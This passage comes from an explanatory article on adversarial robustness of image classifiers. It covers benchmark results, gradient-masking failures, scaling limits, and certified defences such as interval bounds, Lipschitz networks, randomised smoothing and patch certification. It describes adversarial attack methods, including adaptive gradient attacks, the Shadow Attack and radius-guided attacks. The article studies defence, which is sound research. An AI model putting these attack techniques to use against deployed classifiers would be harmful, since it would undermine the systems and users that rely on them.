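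A newer system, MimicDiffusion, had reported a robust accuracy of 92.67%. It builds its picture from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide, but the original test hadn't calculated the gradient through that guidance. When the gradient was calculated correctly and the attacker needed to fool only one of 128 copies, robust accuracy fell to 2.73%. The ICLR study had found much the same mistake seven years earlier.

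The one-success rule is harsher in some settings than in others. A spammer can resend a message until it gets through, but a service that records its queries could detect repeated submissions of the same picture.

### The best results so far

On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, RobustBench gives these figures:

| Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Under AutoAttack | Lowest known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
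| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same network with MeanSparse added, 2024 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |

MeanSparse removes small variations in a trained network's internal activity. It has the highest AutoAttack score, so *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) names it the most robust model. But an adaptive attack using BPDA reduced its score to 73.10%, slightly below that of the same network without MeanSparse. Two other networks with MeanSparse also fell below their unmodified versions. On CIFAR-10, one fell from 72.08% to 68.94%, compared with 71.07% without MeanSparse. On CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 classes, RobustBench shows the other falling from 44.78% to 42.25%, compared with 42.66% without it. The apparent gain seems to have come from another masked gradient.

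The record is 73.71%, set in 2024. The leaderboard had no later entries as of April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks Bartoldson and colleagues' network first.

For ImageNet the usual budget is half as large, 4/255. The top model in Bunzel's list has 78.80% accuracy on unaltered photographs and 62.12% under AutoAttack. It also uses MeanSparse, so its true robustness may be lower. It may not be the best model either, because *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) trained a very large network on about a billion pictures from the web and beat the earlier record by 11.4 points. The leading entry at the time had 59.56%, so the new record would be about 71%.

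### What robustness costs in ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report their accuracy on unaltered images without saying what an ordinary network would have achieved. Bunzel worked out the difference for all 186 models that RobustBench lists in four settings. The last column covers only the models for which he found a published result for exactly the same architecture. (The captions of the paper's figures give some conflicting numbers; these come from its tables.)

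| Images and budget | Models | Average accuracy, unaltered | Average robust accuracy | Points below the best ordinary model | Points below the same architecture with ordinary training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 | 7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 of 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 | 4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 | 14.0 (10 models) |
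| ImageNet, ℓ∞ of 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 | 8.5 (30 models) |

The last column is the fairer measure of how much the training lowers accuracy, because the best ordinary models often have newer designs or more data. The figures are averages over many years of work, and the leading networks do better. Bartoldson and colleagues' network is only 1.1 points below the ordinary network on RobustBench, but training it took 300 million synthetic images, and the best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5% accuracy.

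Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often attackers turn up. Suppose that a share p of all inputs comes from attackers who stay within the budget, and that an ordinary network gets all of those wrong. If a is the ordinary network's accuracy on unaltered inputs, c the hardened network's, and r the hardened network's robust accuracy, then the hardened one makes fewer mistakes overall when

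p > (a − c) / (a − c + r)

For the record network, this gives 1.5% when compared with the ordinary network on RobustBench, and 7.3% when compared with a classifier that has 99.5% accuracy. The calculation treats every mistake as equally bad. A bank might accept many honest mistakes to prevent one fraud, while the maker of a photo-sorting app would accept hardly any.

The lower accuracy also makes the "test set attack" easier. An attacker needs about 16 ordinary pictures on average against the record network, compared with 200 against the best ordinary network.

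### More data, larger networks and a ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know why the problem remained unsolved even for a set of images as simple as CIFAR-10. They trained networks of 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, then fitted a formula to the loss:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow, but E does not. The quality of the synthetic images affects both B and E.

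According to the formula, the previous record network was too large for the amount of data its developers had used. With the same amount of computing, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third of its size on more images and got 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the previous record network. Their own record network is larger again and processed 500 million images in training, equivalent to 10,000 passes through the original training set.

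The formula also predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Getting close to that would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of 2024, while the record network took a little over 10²¹ operations. Extrapolating across nine orders of magnitude is uncertain, and a better training method would change the formula, but these figures make it unlikely that scaling up current methods will solve the problem.

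To explain the ceiling, the researchers examined the 2,629 test images that AutoAttack had caused their best network to misclassify. Three members of the team labelled the altered images and later the originals, and GPT-4 labelled the altered ones. On average, the people labelled about 64% of the altered images correctly, compared with well over 80% of the originals. The researchers counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the correct label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images were invalid, or 7.3% of the whole test set.

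In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network because the attack had drawn, for example, a recognisable bird over a horse. The other invalid images no longer showed anything clearly. Assuming people would have classified the remaining 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the full attacked set would be 90.46%, almost exactly where the formula levels off.

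The match is suggestive but could be a coincidence. Three people took part, all of them authors or colleagues who knew what the study was about, and the images are so small that even some of the originals are hard to recognise. The central finding, that changes of eight brightness steps are enough to make people misread images, doesn't depend on the exact percentage. Sharif and colleagues had shown the same effect with changes of about 25 steps, and had conceded that smaller changes might be harmless.

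Researchers routinely call changes of this size imperceptible, as Bartoldson and colleagues do in the first sentence of their abstract. But their own result shows that how visible a change is depends on the network under attack as well as on ε. Against an ordinary network, an attacker can use the eight steps to add faint noise, and the horse still looks like a horse to people. Such noise doesn't fool a hardened network, so the attacker has to use the same eight steps to draw shapes, which people look at too.

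A viewer who sees only the finished image of a bird may not suspect any editing, so the change can still be imperceptible in the strict sense. But the original label no longer fits, and a network that answers "bird" gives the same answer as a person would. When the invalid images are left out, the record network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and people's accuracy rises to 96.46%. To be perfectly robust at 8/255, a network would have to label some pictures "horse" that no person would call horses.

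### Changes outside the budget

Adversarial training teaches a network to resist the changes used in training, but other kinds of change can be equally small by another measure. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image lets an attacker change all 3,072 values by about 2.3 brightness steps each, or a single value by 127. Training on ℓ∞ changes of up to eight steps includes many small changes spread across the image, but never a change of 127 steps to one value.

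Even under the norm used in training, a network has little protection against changes larger than those it was trained on. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit classifier to withstand ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, and its accuracy fell sharply just above that size. They also reported good resistance to ℓ2 changes as large as 4.5, but the Square Attack later defeated the network with much smaller ones.

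Most evidence suggests that ℓ∞ training also helps little against other kinds of change. Laidlaw and colleagues' ℓ∞-trained classifier got almost everything wrong when the attacker could also warp or recolour the picture. Kassis and colleagues' smooth changes cut the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network to 0.78%, or two images out of 256. If robust accuracy were that low, the break-even share of attackers in the earlier calculation would rise from 1.5% to 59%. A patch can change a few pixels by any amount, so it also lies outside any small ℓ∞ budget, and Gilmer and colleagues' tests with random lines drawn across digits suggest that the training helps little against patches.

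Talluri describes a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the worst combination for each model, accuracy was below random guessing, partly because the strongest attacks were so strong. But in Talluri's own tests on leading CIFAR-10 models, accuracy under the worst of several kinds of change was 23.5 points below the average across them, so a good average is a poor guide to how a model will do against an attacker who can choose the kind of change.

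Adversarial training offers some protection against unfamiliar attacks. In SCOOTER, which targeted an adversarially trained network, five of the six attacks failed on most images, and people noticed the changes, perhaps because a hardened network is harder to fool. Forcing attackers to make noticeable changes helps when a guard or moderator is watching. It doesn't help against a phisher who uses a new background picture, because that change was already visible.

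## Proving that small changes cannot alter the answer

A network that withstands every known attack may still fail against one that nobody has tried. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that, for a given input, no perturbation below a certain size, called the certified radius, can change the model's answer, whatever method the attacker uses. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model labels correctly and certifies at a given radius.

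Attacks give an upper bound on a network's robust accuracy, and certificates give a lower bound. If a network still gets 70% of images right under the strongest known attack, and certificates cover 40% of the images, its true robust accuracy is between 40% and 70%.

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a certificate guarantees that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. A model that is confidently wrong about an image can have a certificate for the wrong answer.

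### Carrying a range through a network

Interval bound propagation is the simplest way to get a certificate. It replaces each input value with the range the attacker could move it through, then works out the lowest and highest value each unit in the network could take.

Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units. Each unit is a ReLU, which passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero:

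h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

score = h₁ − h₂ − 0.5

A positive score means "cat" and a negative one means "dog". The input is (0.5, 0.4), and the attacker may move each value by up to 0.1.

| Quantity | Original | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| x₂ | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 0.9 | 0.7 to 1.1 |
| x₁ − x₂ | 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.3 |
| h₁ | 0.9 | 0.7 to 1.1 |
| h₂ | 0.1 | 0 to 0.3 |
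| Score | 0.3 | −0.1 to 0.6 |

The range for the score includes negative numbers, so the method can't rule out "dog" and gives no certificate. If the attacker could move each value by only 0.05, the range would be 0.1 to 0.5, and the answer "cat" would be certain.

No change of up to 0.1 can actually make this network answer "dog". The score of −0.1 combines the lowest h₁, which needs x₁ to be 0.4, with the highest h₂, which needs x₁ to be 0.6. The method does not account for both units sharing the same inputs, so its ranges are too wide. Here it can certify changes of just under 0.075, half the true limit of 0.15. In a deep network, the extra width usually grows from layer to layer, so developers train networks to keep the ranges narrow.

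### Tighter bounds

A better method keeps track of how each unit depends on the inputs. It replaces the bent graph of a ReLU with straight lines that lie above and below it. When x₁ − x₂ is between −0.1 and 0.3, h₂ is never more than 0.75(x₁ − x₂) + 0.075. The score is therefore at least

(x₁ + x₂) − 0.75(x₁ − x₂) − 0.075 − 0.5 = 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.575

This is lowest when x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.3, where it equals 0.05. That is above zero, so the answer can't change.

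Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves that the answer is stable or finds a change that alters it. One approach is to split the problem into cases. If x₁ − x₂ is positive, the score is 2x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 0.1. If x₁ − x₂ is negative, h₂ is zero and the score is x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 0.2. Each unit that could be on or off doubles the number of cases, so there are soon too many to check. The general problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so probably no method is fast on all of them.

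The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines these ideas. It uses gradients to adjust the straight lines so that the bounds are as tight as possible, and splits the problem into cases when the bounds alone don't settle the question. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that it came first among 13 tools with 2,344.0 points. Vibecheck, whose developers had an AI write the code, came second with 2,278.6, and the third-placed tool had 1,813.6.

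The competition's benchmarks include six image networks that their developer had trained to be easy to certify. The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet, and all the budgets are measured in the ℓ∞ norm.

| Images and budget | Network | Accuracy, unaltered | Certified accuracy | Verifier ran out of time |
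| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

A guarantee at 8/255 greatly reduces accuracy on unaltered images. The best adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 gets 93.68% of unaltered images right and 73.71% under attack, while the better of the two certified networks gets 57.19% and 35.49%.

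At 2/255, the wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but it isn't necessarily less robust. If every image on which the verifier ran out of time were safe, the wide network would reach 74.61% and the standard one 72.62%.

Verifiers sometimes give wrong results. Ladner and colleagues recorded one incorrect result for α,β-CROWN, 94 for the fourth-placed tool and 955 for an early prototype. These counts include claims of a successful attack that lacked a valid example. Some benchmarks deliberately include harmful changes that ordinary attacks rarely find, to catch verifiers that wrongly rule such changes out. Rounding is another problem, because the proofs concern exact numbers and computers use approximate ones. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance when checking whether a change was within the limits, so a proof and a counterexample could both count as correct. The 2026 rules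 require the altered input to be strictly within the limits.

### Networks with bounded sensitivity

A developer can avoid much of this analysis by building the network so that its sensitivity is known in advance. A function has a Lipschitz constant L if its output never moves more than L times as far as its input. If the top score leads the next one by a margin m, then under the ℓ2 norm the certified radius is

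R = m / (√2 · L)

With L = 1 and a lead of 0.5, the radius is about 0.35. A single run of the model gives both its answer and this certificate.

For an ordinary network, the easiest way to get an upper limit on L is to multiply the limits for its layers, but the result is usually far too high to be useful. Szegedy and colleagues' layer limits for AlexNet multiply to nearly 800,000. With that value, even a lead of 10 would give a certified radius of only 0.000009.

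Lipschitz networks keep the limit for each layer at 1, so the product is also at most 1. Many use orthogonal matrices, which can rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Developers must also train the network to give the right label a large lead, or the certificates will be valid but cover only tiny changes. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same CIFAR-10 photograph. An ordinary ResNet-56 gave its answer a lead of 10.2, but a change of about 0.07 was enough to erase it. A Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24.

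One obstacle is that the attention layers in transformers, the design behind most leading AI models, have no finite Lipschitz constant. Researchers have built modified attention layers with a finite constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

The software can be wrong here too. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check that found serious errors in one certifier. In one demonstration, the certifier certified 98.42% of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although at least that share had adversarial examples within that distance. A popular way of calculating L approaches the true value from below, so a program that stops too early gets a value that is too small and a radius that is too large.

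### Adding noise and taking the majority answer

Randomised smoothing can give certificates for a classifier of any size or design. It adds different random noise to many copies of the input and runs the classifier on each. The smoothed classifier's answer is the most common label.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how much protection this gives. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. No perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

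R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the majority answer. As before, Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

Suppose σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) ≈ −1.28, so

R ≈ 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64

The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and an attacker who moves the image also moves the cloud. In the worst case, every wrong answer lies behind a flat boundary and the attacker moves the image straight towards it. If 10% of the cloud is behind the boundary, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from the image. A move of 0.5 leaves about 61% of the cloud on the right side, and a move of 0.64 leaves exactly half. Ford and colleagues used the same flat boundary to estimate where a network's nearest mistake lies. Cohen and colleagues proved that no other arrangement of the wrong answers is better for the attacker,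 so here the boundary gives a guarantee.

The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical ℓ2 length of about 194, roughly 300 times the radius in the example. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) explains that an ordinary classifier does badly on such images, so p_A is low and the certified radii are small. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their classifiers on noisy images.

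### The cost of sampling

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so the developer has to estimate it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the most common label, then another 100,000 to estimate its probability. They replaced p_A in the formula with a lower limit, chosen so that the chance of certifying too large a radius was at most 0.1%. An operator who certified a million images this way could expect up to 1,000 overstated radii.

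With 100,000 copies, using the lower limit reduces the radius only slightly. If 90% of them agree, the limit is about 0.897 and the radius in the example falls from 0.64 to 0.63. With 1,000 copies, the radius falls to about 0.55.

Certifying a large radius takes many copies even when the classifier never makes a mistake. The table shows the largest radius that can be certified at σ = 0.5 if the classifier gives every copy the same label.

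| Noisy copies | Lower limit for p_A | Largest radius |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

A thousand times as much computation gives a certified radius only about 2.5 times as large. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph, and *RRISE* (2026) puts the time to certify 50,000 of them at over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) still treats the large number of samples as one of the main limitations of randomized smoothing.

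An operator who wants only an answer, without a radius, can use far fewer copies. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' system answered in 0.15 seconds, but it declined to answer for 12% of photographs because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it declined for 1%. An attacker can exploit this with a change just inside the certified radius. The majority label stays the same, but the change can make the vote so close that the system often declines.

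### Progress since 2019

Cohen and colleagues' classifiers were the first to combine the exact radius with full-size ImageNet photographs. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) made the biggest later improvement in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* by putting a diffusion model in front of the classifier to remove the noise from each copy. Both models were publicly available and needed no further training. Running the diffusion model for a single step worked better than running all its steps, perhaps because the later steps add new noise and destroy information.

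The purification systems that Kassis and colleagues broke work in a similar way, but their designers had relied on failed attacks as evidence of robustness. Carlini and colleagues count votes over thousands of copies and claim only the radius that Cohen's theorem allows, so a better attack can't reduce their certified accuracy.

The strongest recent results without sampling come from Lipschitz networks. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) introduces a way to keep matrices orthogonal during training with less computation, and uses it to build networks with up to two billion weights. The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet at different ℓ2 radii. The second row gives the best figure from several methods at each radius.

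| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original smoothing, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Best other smoothing methods by 2022 | 57.0% | 44.6% | 30.4% | 23.4% |
| Smoothing with a diffusion model, 2022 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Largest Lipschitz network, 2026 | | 22.4% | | |

The diffusion model helps most at small radii. At a radius of 3.0, the image needs so much noise that other methods do better. Jang (2024), in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, improved on earlier denoising methods at every radius tested. The denoiser sometimes turns an image into something else, so Jang fine-tuned the classifier only on denoised images that the classifier's confidence suggested were still faithful to the originals.

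At a radius of 1.0, the Lipschitz network's certified accuracy is less than half that of smoothing with a diffusion model, but the network needs one run instead of 10,000 and has no sampling error. Its accuracy is also clearly higher than the 14.2% of an earlier Lipschitz network. At a radius of 36/255, or 0.14, Hu and colleagues reached 41.2%. The best earlier network, from 2025, reached 37.6%, or 40.7% when its developers added synthetic training images. Extra data therefore achieved most of the gain at that radius, with a network less than a twentieth of the size.

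### How small the certified changes are

An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 may sound generous beside an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, but on a large image it is much stricter. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image, a change of length 0.5 has a root-mean-square size of

0.5 / √150,528 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.33 of a brightness level. An ordinary 8-bit file can't even store a change of a third of a level. The budget of 4/255 allows a length of

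(4/255) × √150,528 ≈ 6.1

which is 12 times as long.

| Change to a 224 by 224 colour image | ℓ2 length |
| --- | --- |
| One value by 127 levels | 0.50 |
| Every value by 1 level | 1.5 |
| Every value by 4 levels | 6.1 |
| Every value by 8 levels | 12.2 |
| A square covering 2% of the image, from black to white | 55 |

A certificate with a radius of 0.5 doesn't cover making a whole photograph one level brighter, which nobody would notice. An attacker can change only about 16,000 values, 11% of the image, by one level each before reaching the limit. Even a much larger radius would not cover slight rotations and shifts.

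An ℓ2 certificate also gives an ℓ∞ one, because limiting the change to each value limits the total length of the change. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) notes that researchers have reached leading ℓ∞ results by converting smoothing certificates this way. For ImageNet at 4/255, the conversion would need an ℓ2 radius of 6.1. With 100,000 noisy copies, no radius can exceed about 3.8σ, so the noise level σ would have to be at least 1.6. That is more noise than Carlini and colleagues used in any of their ImageNet tests, where certified accuracy had already fallen to 13.1% at a radius of 3.0.

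### Altered images with certificates

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, got certificates for wrong answers by exploiting the fact that a change with a large norm can still be hard for people to notice. Their "Shadow Attack" looks for an image that the model mislabels and certifies. It penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, a large overall shift in any colour, and unequal changes to red, green and blue, but it doesn't limit the norm of the perturbation. The result is a smooth pattern of lighter and darker areas, somewhat like a shadow.

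To fool a smoothed classifier, the attack had to cause most noisy copies of an image to get the same wrong label, so each step averaged the loss over 400 copies. The least restricted version of the attack found an adversarial example for every image on which the classifier gave an answer. The table shows the average certified radii.

| Images | σ | Unaltered | Altered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
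| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the altered images looked safer than genuine ones to anyone who relied on the radius. On ImageNet with more noise, their radii were clearly smaller, although the paper's text describes them as larger on average for all the settings. (To save computing time, the researchers tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong labels for each ImageNet photograph, so a full search might have found larger radii.)

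They also attacked CIFAR-10 networks that use interval bounds. At 2/255, the smaller networks gave certified but wrong answers to 46% of altered images on average, and certified, correct answers to 42% of unaltered ones. At 8/255, the figures were 33% and 28%.

None of this contradicts the mathematics, because the attacker made a change larger than the guarantee covered. If an original has a radius of 0.47 and its altered version has a different label and a radius of 0.65, the two certified regions can't overlap, so the images must be at least 1.12 apart. Ghiasi and colleagues relied on their own judgment that the changes were hard to notice, and they report no test with viewers.

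### Certificates for patches

A certificate can cover a change that anyone can see, as long as someone can define it mathematically. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes PatchCleanser, which protects against a patch of limited size anywhere in the image, whatever values the attacker gives its pixels.

The defence runs the classifier on the image repeatedly, each time with a mask covering a different part. The mask positions are close enough together that at least one of them hides the whole patch. If all the answers agree, the defence returns that answer. If one differs from the majority, the defence keeps the mask that produced it and tries a second mask in each position. It accepts the minority answer only if the second mask never changes it.

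The certificate requires the classifier to label the unaltered image correctly under every pair of masks. If the first mask hides the patch, the classifier therefore gives the correct label wherever the second mask goes. A wrong answer can't pass the second round, because one of the second masks will hide the patch and restore the correct label.

On ImageNet, PatchCleanser had 83.9% accuracy on unaltered photographs and 62.1% certified accuracy against a square patch covering 2% of the image. Such a patch can change the image by an ℓ2 distance of 55, far more than any radius in the earlier table.

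Certified defence against patches worked poorly on traffic signs until researchers trained the networks on partly masked signs. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) found that two ordinary networks had certified accuracies of 1.7% and 4.8% against a patch covering 2.4% of the image, because they often misread signs with parts hidden. The new training raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0%, while accuracy on unaltered signs fell by 0.6 and 2.4 points. When the researchers tested the defence with a patch attack, accuracy was 80.9% and 85.7%. The patches were designed to fool the networks without the defence, so an attack adapted to the defence could lower those figures, but not below the certified ones.

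Certifying an image took 666 runs of the classifier, which is a lot for a car but far fewer than smoothing needs. The guarantee also covers only patches up to the size the developer assumes. It doesn't cover several stickers too far apart for one mask to hide, such as those that fooled a classifier on a real stop sign.

Researchers have also defined certificates for other changes, such as a number of edits to a text. But even when a realistic change can be defined, the amount that anyone can certify may be too small to be useful. For example, one of the competition's benchmarks involves slight movements of a robot's camera, and the example movement it gives is a hundredth of a millimetre.

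### What an operator can conclude

Before putting a model into use, an operator can treat certified accuracy as a minimum. If real inputs resemble the test set and attackers can't exceed the radius, accuracy won't fall below that figure, even against attacks that nobody has invented yet. (With smoothing, this holds apart from the small sampling error.)

A certificate for a single incoming image is easier to misread, because the operator sees only the image that arrived. Suppose an insurer's model labels a skin photograph "melanoma" with a certified radius of 0.5. If somebody altered the photograph by less than 0.5, the original would have got the same label. But the insurer doesn't know whether the change was that small, since a photograph that a doctor took with a patch stuck on the camera's lens could also get a certificate. Nor does the insurer know whether "melanoma" was the right label.

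Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that calling such a proof a "guarantee" can make users less safe if it persuades them to skip other precautions. They give the example of a classifier that returns the same label for every input with a constant probability of 75%. It can certify every answer, although most of them are wrong.

Another recommendation is to show certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. An attacker who knows the certified radius can skip searching inside it, because no change that small alters the answer. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) used the radius in an attack that found the smallest adversarial change 74% more often than comparable attacks and cut the median size of the change by more than 10%. An operator can prevent this by keeping the radius in internal records and returning only the label.
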